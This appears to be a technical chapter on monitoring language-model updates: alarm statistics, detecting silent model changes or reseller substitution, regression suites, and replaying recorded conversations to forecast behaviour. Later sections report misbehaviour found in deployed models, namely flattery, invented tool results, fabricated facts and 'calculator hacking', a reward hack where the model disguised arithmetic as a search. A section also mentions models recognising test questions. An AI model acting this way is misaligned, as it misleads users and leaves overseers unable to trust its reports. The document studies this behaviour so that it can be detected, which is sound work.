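*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about 100 everyday tasks on leading models every day, for less than $50 a run. In a trial run in late July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's score appeared to fall within days, and on 29 July OpenAI reported that it had changed the model after release. That change may have caused the drop, but the drop could also be ordinary variation. Each changed answer moves the score by about a point, and during two weeks in August the scores varied enough that GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 kept swapping places at the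 top.

A sensible operator runs both. Rao and colleagues list the best frequency for monitoring among the questions that practitioners haven't settled.

### Setting alarms

If an operator tests twenty independent metrics every day at the 1% level, it should expect

$$20 \times 30 \times 0.01 = 6$$

false alarms in a 30-day month with no real change. On any given day, the chance of at least one is 18%. Staff who investigate six false alarms a month soon stop investigating.

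To get one false alarm a month, the operator would have to test each metric at about the 0.17% level, which makes small changes harder to detect. Alternatively, it could raise an alarm only when the same metric fails on two consecutive days. If the days are independent, this reduces the six false alarms a month to about 0.06, but delays detection by a day.

A *control chart* plots a metric over time, with a centre line at its usual value and limits on either side, normally three standard deviations away. If the assistant sends 10,000 replies a day and 1.8% of them are refusals, random variation alone gives the daily refusal rate a standard deviation of 0.13 percentage points, so the limits are about 1.4% and 2.2%. The rate varies more than that in real traffic, partly because people ask different things at weekends. The operator should therefore calculate the limits from past daily values,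 preferably after adjusting for the mix of requests, and compare each day with the same day in earlier weeks.

If the daily values follow a normal distribution, one metric crosses these limits by chance about once in 370 days, and twenty metrics together produce a false alarm about every 18 days. The chart detects large jumps quickly but small, lasting changes slowly. If a metric rises permanently by one standard deviation, the alarm takes 44 days on average.

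A *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart is faster because it adds up small deviations. If $z_t$ is the number of standard deviations by which today's value exceeds the usual one, the running total is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

and the alarm sounds when $S_t$ passes 5. Ordinary fluctuations keep returning the total to zero, but a permanent rise of one standard deviation adds half a point a day and triggers the alarm in about 10 days. A false alarm occurs about once in two and a half years. To catch falls as well, the operator runs a second total with the sign of $z_t$ reversed.

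Checking a test repeatedly as data arrive and stopping at the first significant result also raises the false alarm rate. If nothing has changed and someone looks ten times at a test designed for one look at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%. An *anytime-valid* test keeps that chance below 5% however often anyone looks. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes such a test as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The betting starts with a wealth of 1, and the test raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false alarm rate.

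Suppose the usual refusal rate is 2% and the operator wants to detect a rise to 4%. Each refusal doubles the wealth (4/2), and every other reply multiplies it by 0.98 (96/98). If the rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is

$$0.02 \times \frac{4}{2} + 0.98 \times \frac{96}{98} = 1$$

so the bets are fair, and the chance of ever turning 1 into 20 with fair bets is at most 1 in 20. If the rate has risen to 4%, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 400 replies. If it has risen only to 2.5%, however, the wealth tends to shrink and may never reach 20, so the operator has to choose bets that suit the smallest change it cares about.

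### A customer's view from outside

A company that uses a model through an API can't see the provider's records and often learns of a change only when its own product breaks. The best-known attempt to measure such changes is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023). They found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1% between the March and June 2023 versions, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

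The first version of the study used only primes and found a larger fall in accuracy, from 98% to 2%, according to a Fortune report, *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple...* (Confino, 2023). In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that the fall reflected a change in behaviour rather than ability. They added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". By their results, neither version could tell primes from composites.

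The revised study tested equal numbers of primes and composites, and the March version still did much better than chance. Narayanan and Kapoor's result probably differs because they chose different composites. They used products of two primes with no factor below 30, while the revised study drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about half of which are even and therefore easy to recognise.

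The June version had also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of the measured decline came from a change in how the model responded to the prompt.

The study's coding test had a similar flaw. It counted a reply as a success only if the whole reply ran as a program, so a correct program with an explanation around it failed. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such failures don't show a loss of ability, but they also note that a change in format can break a customer's product. Customers should record separately whether an answer is correct and whether their software can read it.

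### Has the provider changed the model?

Accuracy tests can miss a change that leaves the score the same. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the distribution of replies with that of a trusted reference, such as the same API last month or a copy of an open model. It uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a kernel that counts the positions at which two replies have the same character or token.

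With 25 prompts and about 10 replies to each, the test caught a typical alteration 77% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate. The alterations included storing the weights at lower precision, which saves money. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) for Meta's Llama models. Replies from 11 of them differed from those produced by the weights Meta had released. For one model, the replies from Perplexity's version differed from those of Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5's did.

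Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that running this test every hour would cost about $146 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. They propose another test that costs 14 cents a year. It sends the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, together with the *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the leading candidates for that token. These numbers fluctuate slightly because of rounding, so the test compares their averages over several requests. It can detect a single step of further training.

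Between June and December 2025, the researchers applied the method to 189 endpoints, most of them for only part of that time, and found 37 suspected changes. To limit false alarms, they counted a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above a fixed minimum. No provider confirmed a change, but Nebius AI replied that it makes changes regularly. The method's main limitation is that it needs log probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

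The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's text output. It searches for *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the response. At temperature 0, a model normally gives the same first token every time, even after a slight change to its weights. On a border input, it gives sometimes one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and then only one of them appears.

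They found border inputs for 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints. They also monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier set for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One change matched an entry in the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

### Is a reseller serving the right model?

Customers who buy access through a reseller also face the risk of substitution, in which the reseller serves a cheaper model under an expensive one's name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) separates detecting substitution from detecting changes in an endpoint that the provider considers the same model throughout. Harmless differences in settings should trigger a test for change but not a test for substitution.

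Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ask about facts so obscure that a model can barely recall them. The model may still give the same answer every time, sometimes a wrong one, and other models are less likely to give that answer. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask the model to pick a number, letter or colour and compare how often it makes each choice. This test costs very little to run but is sensitive to settings. It gave a false alarm every time they made large changes to the system prompt or settings of GPT-6 Sol.

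Some resellers may substitute a cheaper model for only a fraction of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, scores how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. It adjusts for shifts that affect all the replies, such as a different temperature, and then counts the replies that remain surprising. When the researchers set alarm thresholds high enough to tolerate legitimate differences in settings, Model Equality Testing never detected a 10% substitution in 200 requests. API-TAIL usually did, but it needs the advertised model's weights, so it can't check closed models such as Claude and GPT-6.

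The detection figures in the table come from each method's own tests, so they aren't directly comparable. AUC is the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The yearly costs assume hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Signal | Source | Detection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of replies | Gao and colleagues | 77% of alterations (median) | Under $1 per audit |
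| Log probabilities | Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | AUC 0.92 | $0.14 a year |
| Border inputs | Chauvin and colleagues (2026) | AUC 0.90 | $2.20 a year |
| Obscure facts | Fang and colleagues | All 155 substitutions; no false alarms in 16 trials | About $0.67 per audit of GPT-6 Astra |
| Arbitrary choices | Miao and colleagues | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four models | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit |
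| Surprising replies | *API-TAIL* | At least 69% detection of a 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings | Under $0.16 per audit, plus computing |

Fang and colleagues had no false alarms in 16 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 17%, although they also had none in 30 further trials with varied settings. The 13 of 16 settings reported for API-TAIL do not include a case in which the test never detected a 10% substitution. The substitute in that case was an older Qwen model, run with default settings on its developer's own platform.

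An alarm from any of these methods shows only that the replies have changed or differ from the reference. The cause could be new weights, a new system prompt or different hardware, and it may not affect the customer's own task. A customer can run a cheap check every hour and, after an alarm, test the model on a fixed set of its tasks.

A pass is weaker evidence than an alarm. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Model Equality Testing on unofficial resellers, warns that a pass doesn't prove a reseller honest, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A dishonest reseller that recognises a probe can also send it to the genuine model and everything else to a cheap one. An obscure factual question is harder to recognise as a probe than the single letter "x", because it looks more like ordinary traffic.

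## Testing an update on fixed sets of tasks

The methods described so far detect a change after it happens. An operator planning its own update can check for harm beforehand by running the current version and the candidate on the same fixed tasks and comparing the results. Software engineers call such a set of tasks a *regression suite* because it is used to find regressions, things the old version did well and the new one does worse.

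### What the suite contains

A suite for the shop's refund agent might have five parts. The examples are invented.

| Part | Example | When a failure blocks the release |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tasks | Calculate the refund on three items, one of them discounted | If the score falls by more than a set margin |
| Safety cases | Someone asks for another customer's address | Always |
| Promised behaviours | The agent offers no refund outside the policy | Always |
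| Past faults | The agent needs an order number that the customer gave ten turns earlier | Always |
| Cases from the shop's own use | Ordinary requests, in the same mix as last month's traffic | If the score falls by more than a set margin |

Public benchmarks can supply some of the capability tasks, but only the shop knows what its customers ask. To turn a past fault into a test, an engineer writes a conversation that triggers it and a rule for recognising the bad reply. She should invent the customer and the order so the shop can keep the test after deleting the original conversation. If ordinary code can apply the rule, for example by checking which order the agent looked up, a grader's mistakes can't affect the result.

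### Which results block a release

Some results should stop a release, while others, such as a change in tone or a score on a new, unvalidated test, should only inform the decision. The operator should decide which are which before seeing any results. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that companies that rent a model write down how it may behave, group their tests by type of risk, and block any update that misses a set standard. In exploratory trials on several model versions, their targeted tests found regressions that did not show up in overall scores.

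The GPT-4o update that flattered users shows what can go wrong when too few tests can block a launch. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block launches, and its release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The company has since committed to treating personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative.

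A single clean run of a safety test case proves little, because by the rule of three it takes about 300 clean runs to show that the failure rate is below 1%. The operator should run the old version equally often, since a case that both versions sometimes fail may be a serious problem without being a regression.

### Prompts and settings need the same suite

The line about reply length in Claude Code's system prompt did measurable damage without any change to the model. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o episode quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A team may be tempted to test a new line in a system prompt less thoroughly than new weights because it takes only a minute to write.

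*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends rerunning the test suite whenever there is a change to the model, the prompt templates, the method of ranking retrieved documents, or a large part of the document collection. Anthropic now runs a broad test suite on each model separately for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

The final test has to cover the exact combination of changes that users will get. OpenAI initially assessed that several changes to GPT-4o had each looked beneficial alone but may together have caused the flattery.

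### Newly broken tasks

Suppose the old and new versions each solve 700 of 1,000 tasks, but the new one fails 80 that the old one solved and solves 80 that the old one failed. The average score is the same, but customers who relied on the 80 lost tasks are worse off.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, calls a task a *negative flip* if the old version got it right and the new version gets it wrong. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the total number of tasks, here 8%. Some later papers divide by the number of tasks the old version got right, which here gives 11%.

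The table shows both rates for small open models. The first row comes from *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), and the rest come from *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026).

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Newly broken, share of all tasks | Newly broken, share of tasks the old version got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
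| Llama 1 to 2 | HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | +0.2 | 10.3% | 14% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | −0.6 | 9.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | MMLU-Pro | +2.1 | 12.2% | 29.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 | 2.4% | 2.6% |

Some of these flips are lucky guesses that the next version didn't repeat. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate how many to expect. If a test has $k$ options per question, and the accuracies before and after are $a$ and $a'$, the share of questions that flip from right to wrong by chance is

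$$\frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a')$$

For Llama 3 to 3.1, with ten options and accuracies of about 32% and 31%, the correction is 5.2% of all questions, more than half of the measured loss of 9.2%. The formula assumes that the two versions guess independently, but successive versions of one model probably share many guesses. The correction is therefore likely to be too large, and the real loss lies between 4% and 9%.

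Running each question several times separates real changes from noise more directly. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) ran 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. In this test, the newer model's average score was 1.6 points higher, and it did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Comparing single runs at temperature 0 missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the changes it flagged were not reliable. Some of the disagreement between the two methods may come from temperature, since the repeated runs used 0.7.

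The losses also clustered by subject. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics but better at law, economics and psychology, while Qwen 3 got worse at law. *CASPER* (2026) therefore tracks regressions by *slice*, a group of related tasks, because an overall average is too coarse and a single failed task may not indicate a real regression. For the shop, a slice might be all the tasks about partial refunds.

Testing many slices produces false alarms, just as testing many metrics does. Holm's procedure, which the software library *evalci* (2026) provides, corrects for this. With 20 slices and a 5% level, it compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

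Developers can sometimes reduce the number of tasks that an update breaks. Echterhoff and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights for the new model. The model with these weights learned to imitate the old version on tokens it predicted wrongly and the new version on the rest. In an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, newly broken tasks on HellaSwag fell from 10.3% to 6.1%, and accuracy rose. The method did little when the new model was already much better than the old one. It also needs both models' token probabilities, which a company that rents a closed model usually can't get in full.

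A team could also send risky requests back to the old version. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of tasks, which they picked by comparing the two versions' probabilities. Accuracy clearly rose in only one of three trials, by 1.8 points on 164 programming problems, or about three more solved.

Merging two models by combining their weights didn't reliably prevent forgetting either, according to Harmon and colleagues. In *ReCatcher* (2025), merging a coding model with a general one made the generated code up to 18% worse in some respects, such as logical correctness.

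### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose the old version solves 70% of all tasks of some kind and the new one solves 67%. How many tasks does an operator need to test to detect the drop?

A two-sided test at the 5% level flags a difference when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The measured difference will fall more than 0.84 standard errors short of the true one only 20% of the time. To catch a true difference δ 80% of the time, the operator therefore needs δ to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. If $V$ is the variance that each task contributes, the standard error with $n$ tasks is $\sqrt{V/n}$, so

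$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

If each version gets its own random tasks, the variances of the two scores add up:

$$V = 0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.67 \times 0.33 \approx 0.431, \qquad n = \frac{7.84 \times 0.431}{0.03^2} \approx 3{,}750$$

The operator needs about 3,750 tasks for each version, 7,500 in all.

If both versions do the same tasks, only those on which they disagree contribute to the variance. The difference is −1 for a newly broken task, +1 for a newly fixed one and 0 for the rest. If the versions disagree on 10% of tasks, $V$ is 0.10 − 0.03², or about 0.10, and

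$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 0.10}{0.03^2} \approx 870$$

Both versions run the same 870 tasks. Miller (2024) recommends this paired design in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* and advises that new test sets contain at least 1,000 questions.

The usual test for paired results of this kind is *McNemar's test*. With $b$ newly broken and $c$ newly fixed tasks, it calculates

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

If an update breaks 65 of 1,000 tasks and fixes 35, $z$ is 30/10 = 3, well above 1.96. When the counts are small, *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* favours a variant called mid-p, which detects more real differences than the traditional exact version.

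Pairing saves fewer tasks when the versions disagree more often. At 20% disagreement, the operator needs about 1,740 tasks instead of 870. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that pairing cut the number of tasks by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 real pairs of models, compared with 4.3 in the worked example.

An operator with a fixed number of tasks can use the same formula to find the smallest fall the test could reliably detect, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) does to check which published gains a test could have detected. With 200 tasks and 10% disagreement, the smallest fall the operator would detect 80% of the time is 6.3 points, so finding no significant fall is poor grounds for a release. A safer rule is to require the confidence interval to exclude any loss larger than the permitted one. If both versions score the same overall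 on 870 tasks with the same rate of disagreement, the 95% interval is about 2.1 points either way, so the update would pass a limit of 3 points but not one of 1 point.

### Repeated runs and related tasks

Running each task several times reduces the part of the variance that comes from random replies. If $\omega^2$ is the variance across tasks of the true difference between the versions, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of their repeated replies, then with $K$ runs per task Miller's formula uses

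$$V = \omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}$$

In his example with 198 tasks, running each task ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6, because more runs don't reduce $\omega^2$. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that $\omega^2$ doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the specific questions in the set. The shop should therefore add runs when testing for past faults, but it needs more tasks to predict how an update will serve customers in general.

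Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce this noise, because that changes the behaviour under test. The operator should test with its production settings.

All these formulas assume independent tasks. Ten rewordings of one refund request provide much less evidence than ten different requests, because a model that fails one will probably fail the others. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points when he treated questions on the same passage as a group, and 0.44 when he treated them as independent. A standard error three times as large means the test needs nine times as many tasks for the same precision. The operator should calculate the standard error by group, and write tasks about new situations rather than reword existing ones.

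### Removing one line at a time

When a long system prompt causes trouble, the operator can measure each line's effect by *ablation*. An engineer runs the suite with the full prompt, removes one line, reruns the same tasks with the same model and settings, and compares the results task by task. She restores the line before removing the next. Anthropic used this method to find the 3% drop caused by its line on reply length.

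Testing a 40-line prompt in full and then with each line removed in turn, on a suite of 870 tasks, takes 41 × 870 = 35,670 task runs. At the 5% significance level, about two lines that have no effect will appear to matter by chance. Screening every line on a few hundred tasks, then retesting the lines that appear to matter on tasks not used in the screening, takes fewer runs but will miss small effects.

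Removing one line at a time can also miss the combined effect of several lines. If two lines both tell the agent to check the refund policy, removing either one may change nothing, but removing both causes the agent to make wrong promises. The engineer should also test removing related lines as a group. If a line seems useless, she should find out why somebody added it before deleting it, since it may prevent a rare fault that the suite doesn't test for.

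The results apply only to the model she tested. The developer and blogger Simon Willison reported in July 2026 that Claude Code's system prompt had recently shrunk by 80%. He also reported that examples and lists of prohibitions, which were once standard advice, can make the newest models' results worse. An operator that moves to a new model should repeat the ablation instead of carrying over every old instruction.

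### How suites wear out

A test suite gets less informative with age. Its answers can leak into a model's training data, particularly if the tasks are public. Engineers can also fit a prompt to the suite by adjusting it until it passes the tests they can see. To check for either problem, the operator can write new tasks of the same kind and difficulty. If a model scores 90% on the old tasks and 75% on the new ones, the old score is probably inflated. The operator can reduce both risks by hiding part of the suite from the people who tune the prompt and by signing a contract that forbids the provider to train on the operator's requests.

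Tasks can also fail to distinguish between versions because they have become too easy or were too hard from the start. In Cacioli's study, 52% of the questions for the Llama pair and 67% for the Qwen pair were useless for detecting change because the models always got them right or always got them wrong. An easy task can still be worth keeping to check that a past fault hasn't returned, but the operator needs harder tasks to see whether a new version is better.

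A suite's scores also depend on its grader, and a newer grader isn't always better. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared human grades of search results with those from successive models given the same prompt. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini turned 28.0% of all grades from right to wrong, which was nearly half of the grades the older model had got right. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, the figure was only 2.3%. With a different prompt, based on a list of questions, GPT-5 Mini agreed with people slightly more often than GPT-4o Mini. An operator that has to change graders should validate the new one and use it to regrade the stored replies from the old version of the system being tested.

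The operator can renew a suite and keep its results comparable by replacing perhaps a tenth of the tasks every quarter and running the current version on both the tasks removed and those added. New tasks should come from recent faults and from topics that have become more common in the traffic. They should also look like real requests, with typos, missing details and changes of subject, because a model may recognise a tidy, self-contained question as a test. Replaying real conversations can also reduce that risk.

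## Replaying recorded conversations through the new model

Before releasing a candidate model, an operator can test how it would have answered people who used the current one. The operator takes recorded conversations, cuts each off after a message from the user, and has the candidate write the next reply. Graders label the replies, and the operator uses the share that show a given behaviour to forecast how often it will occur after release.

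OpenAI calls its version *deployment simulation*. Williams and colleagues tested it on three successive updates to the reasoning models in ChatGPT. Their categories of misbehaviour are refined versions of those in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, which three of the researchers published in December 2025. Replay addresses two weaknesses of fixed test suites: they cover only the failures somebody thought of, and their failure rates don't show how often a failure will occur in ordinary use.

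### The five steps

Suppose the shop wants to put a new model behind its refund agent. Following OpenAI's method, it would take five steps:

1. The shop picks user messages at random from recent conversations. It keeps each chosen message and everything before it, and discards the rest.
2. The candidate writes the next reply, with the system prompt, tools and settings it would have in production.
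3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the shop doesn't yet track.
4. The shop adds any important new kind to its list, freezes a grader for each behaviour, and records the share of replies that each grader flags. These shares are the forecasts.
5. After the release, the shop runs the same graders on the new model's real traffic. It checks whether the audit missed anything, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecast came.

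The same grader produces the forecast and the final measurement, so the two can agree even if the grader is wrong. A forecast that matches the measurement shows that the replay resembled real use, but the operator still has to check the grader against human labels.

The replay is also an approximation. The old model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, so the new model continues an exchange that it might have steered differently. The replay ends with the new model's reply, and no user responds to it. A replay of one reply therefore would not show if a friendlier agent encouraged customers to argue for longer and then gave in on the fifth request. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

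### The conversations and behaviours in OpenAI's test

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who allow such use. The researchers left out employees' chats and the categories already described, such as temporary chats and business traffic. Software removed account links and identifying details before the researchers used the conversations.

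They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine were mostly misaligned conduct, such as inventing the result of a tool call or claiming to be working in the background. GPT-5 graded only the last reply in each conversation.

The researchers compared the forecasts with two simpler ones. The first came from OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts, real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests covered nine of the eleven kinds of disallowed content. The second was that each behaviour would stay as common as it was with the last model.

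### Predicting rises and falls

Nine kinds of content over three updates give 27 changes to predict. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these 13 changes, and the difficult prompts predicted 7. Replay's only miss was a rise in sexual content from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, which the difficult prompts also missed.

Replay therefore correctly predicted five changes that the difficult prompts got wrong, and the reverse never happened. If the two methods were equally good, a split this one-sided would happen about one time in 16. Three of the five changes concerned extremist content, for which the difficult prompts produced no failures from any version. Each of those comparisons was a tie, which the researchers counted as a wrong prediction. Without extremism, replay scores 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 out of 10. Extremist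 replies were also so rare that the rates are based on very few cases. For example, a rate of 2 per 100,000 in a sample of 200,000 is four replies.

Nobody knows before a release which changes will be large. Replay was right on 20 of the 27 changes, and the difficult prompts were right on 16. On the 14 smaller changes, replay was right 8 times, about as often as a coin toss. A small predicted change is therefore weak evidence of what will happen after release.

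### Predicting the rates themselves

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across 60 forecasts. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times the median.

The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. "Fabricated facts" are statements that the model presents as true although its chain of thought indicates otherwise.

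| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

False reports about tools (first row) tripled, and the replay forecast was almost exactly right, whereas assuming no change would have been badly wrong. For harassment, however, the replay forecast was less accurate than assuming no change.

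Over all 20 behaviours, replay was no more accurate than assuming no change. The median error for GPT-5.4, calculated from the published rates, was about 1.5 for both methods. Replay was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9.

For the formal comparison, the researchers scored each forecast $p$ by how surprising it made the real result. If $K$ of $N$ replies showed the behaviour, the score is

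$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big(K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\Big)$$

and a lower score is better. They then averaged the difference between the two forecasts' scores over all the behaviours. To find out whether chance could explain the average, they recalculated it with every possible combination of plus and minus signs on the individual differences. The resulting p-value was 0.66, which provides no support for the claim that replay is better.

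Common behaviours affect this score the most. Replay had a worse average than the no-change forecast only because it predicted the rate of fabricated facts so poorly. If it had predicted the old rate for that behaviour, its average would have been slightly better, though the difference might not have been significant.

Williams and colleagues suspect a constant bias in the replay, which matters most when the real rate hardly changes. An operator can try to cancel such a bias by replaying both models on the same conversations and applying the ratio to the old model's real rate:

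$$\text{forecast} = \text{old real rate} \times \frac{\text{new model's replayed rate}}{\text{old model's replayed rate}}$$

For harassment, the replayed rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. The adjusted forecast is 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or about 54, which is much closer to the real 63.4 than the original forecast. Across all nine kinds of content with published figures, the adjustment lowers the median error from about 1.5 to about 1.25. Nine kinds of content in one update are too few to show that the adjustment works in general, but it requires only one extra replay.

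### Forecasts revised after the release

The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses and forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day. The team therefore made the final forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but too late to inform the release decision.

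After seeing the results, the team found and corrected two mistakes that had favoured replay. One had made the estimates from difficult prompts too weak. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

| Version of the analysis | Closer than "no change" | Closer than difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
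| 20 April, after release but before the team saw outcomes | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected after the team saw outcomes | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Williams and colleagues say that the final result against difficult prompts shouldn't count as confirmation, although its p-value is below 0.05. The forecasts OpenAI had before the release were not significantly better than either alternative. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective and supplied 9 of the 13 large changes in the test of direction.

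### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which GPT-5.1 used the web browser to do arithmetic but presented this as a search. For example, if a user asked for 17% of 2,340, the model might calculate it in the browser and present the step as a lookup. The answer could well be correct, but the user would be misled about where it came from. Williams and colleagues classify this as *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to do something that earns reward in training without doing what the developers intended.

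This behavior was the only significant new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knew of in the ChatGPT traffic it studied. When the researchers replayed GPT-5's conversations through GPT-5.1, their automated audit detected it, so OpenAI could have found it before the release. However, the researchers already knew about the behavior when they ran the test. The old conversations didn't need to contain it, because ordinary requests were enough to trigger it in the new model. Testing only for known faults would have missed it.

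The replay found the habit but forecast its rate poorly. GPT-5.2 did it in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. The replay forecast a fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Anyone relying on the replay would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but it roughly tripled. The researchers acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the current method.

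### Replaying a model on its own traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from production or because users ask the new model different things. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own traffic. Write $r(A \to B)$ for the rate when model $A$ answers conversations recorded from model $B$, and $r(A)$ for $A$'s rate in real use. The forecast error is then the product of two ratios:

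$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}$$

The numerator and denominator of the first ratio on the right use the same model and the same user requests, so a value far from 1 suggests a fault in the simulation. Only the conversations differ in the second ratio, since the model and the simulation are the same.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a behaviour's rate is 12 when the new model answers old conversations, 10 when it answers its own, and 20 in real use. Simulation halves the rate (10/20 = 0.5), while using old conversations raises it by a fifth (12/10 = 1.2). These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is 0.6 of the real rate (12/20).

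For GPT-5.4, most of the large errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues think the main cause was generating the replies with different software from ChatGPT's. They have since corrected this.

An operator can do the full calculation only after the release, but it can test the simulation beforehand by replaying the current model's recent conversations through that same model. If the replayed replies contain far fewer wrong refund promises than the recorded ones, the simulation is missing something, perhaps a tool or a line of the system prompt. The operator should fix that before replaying conversations through the candidate model.

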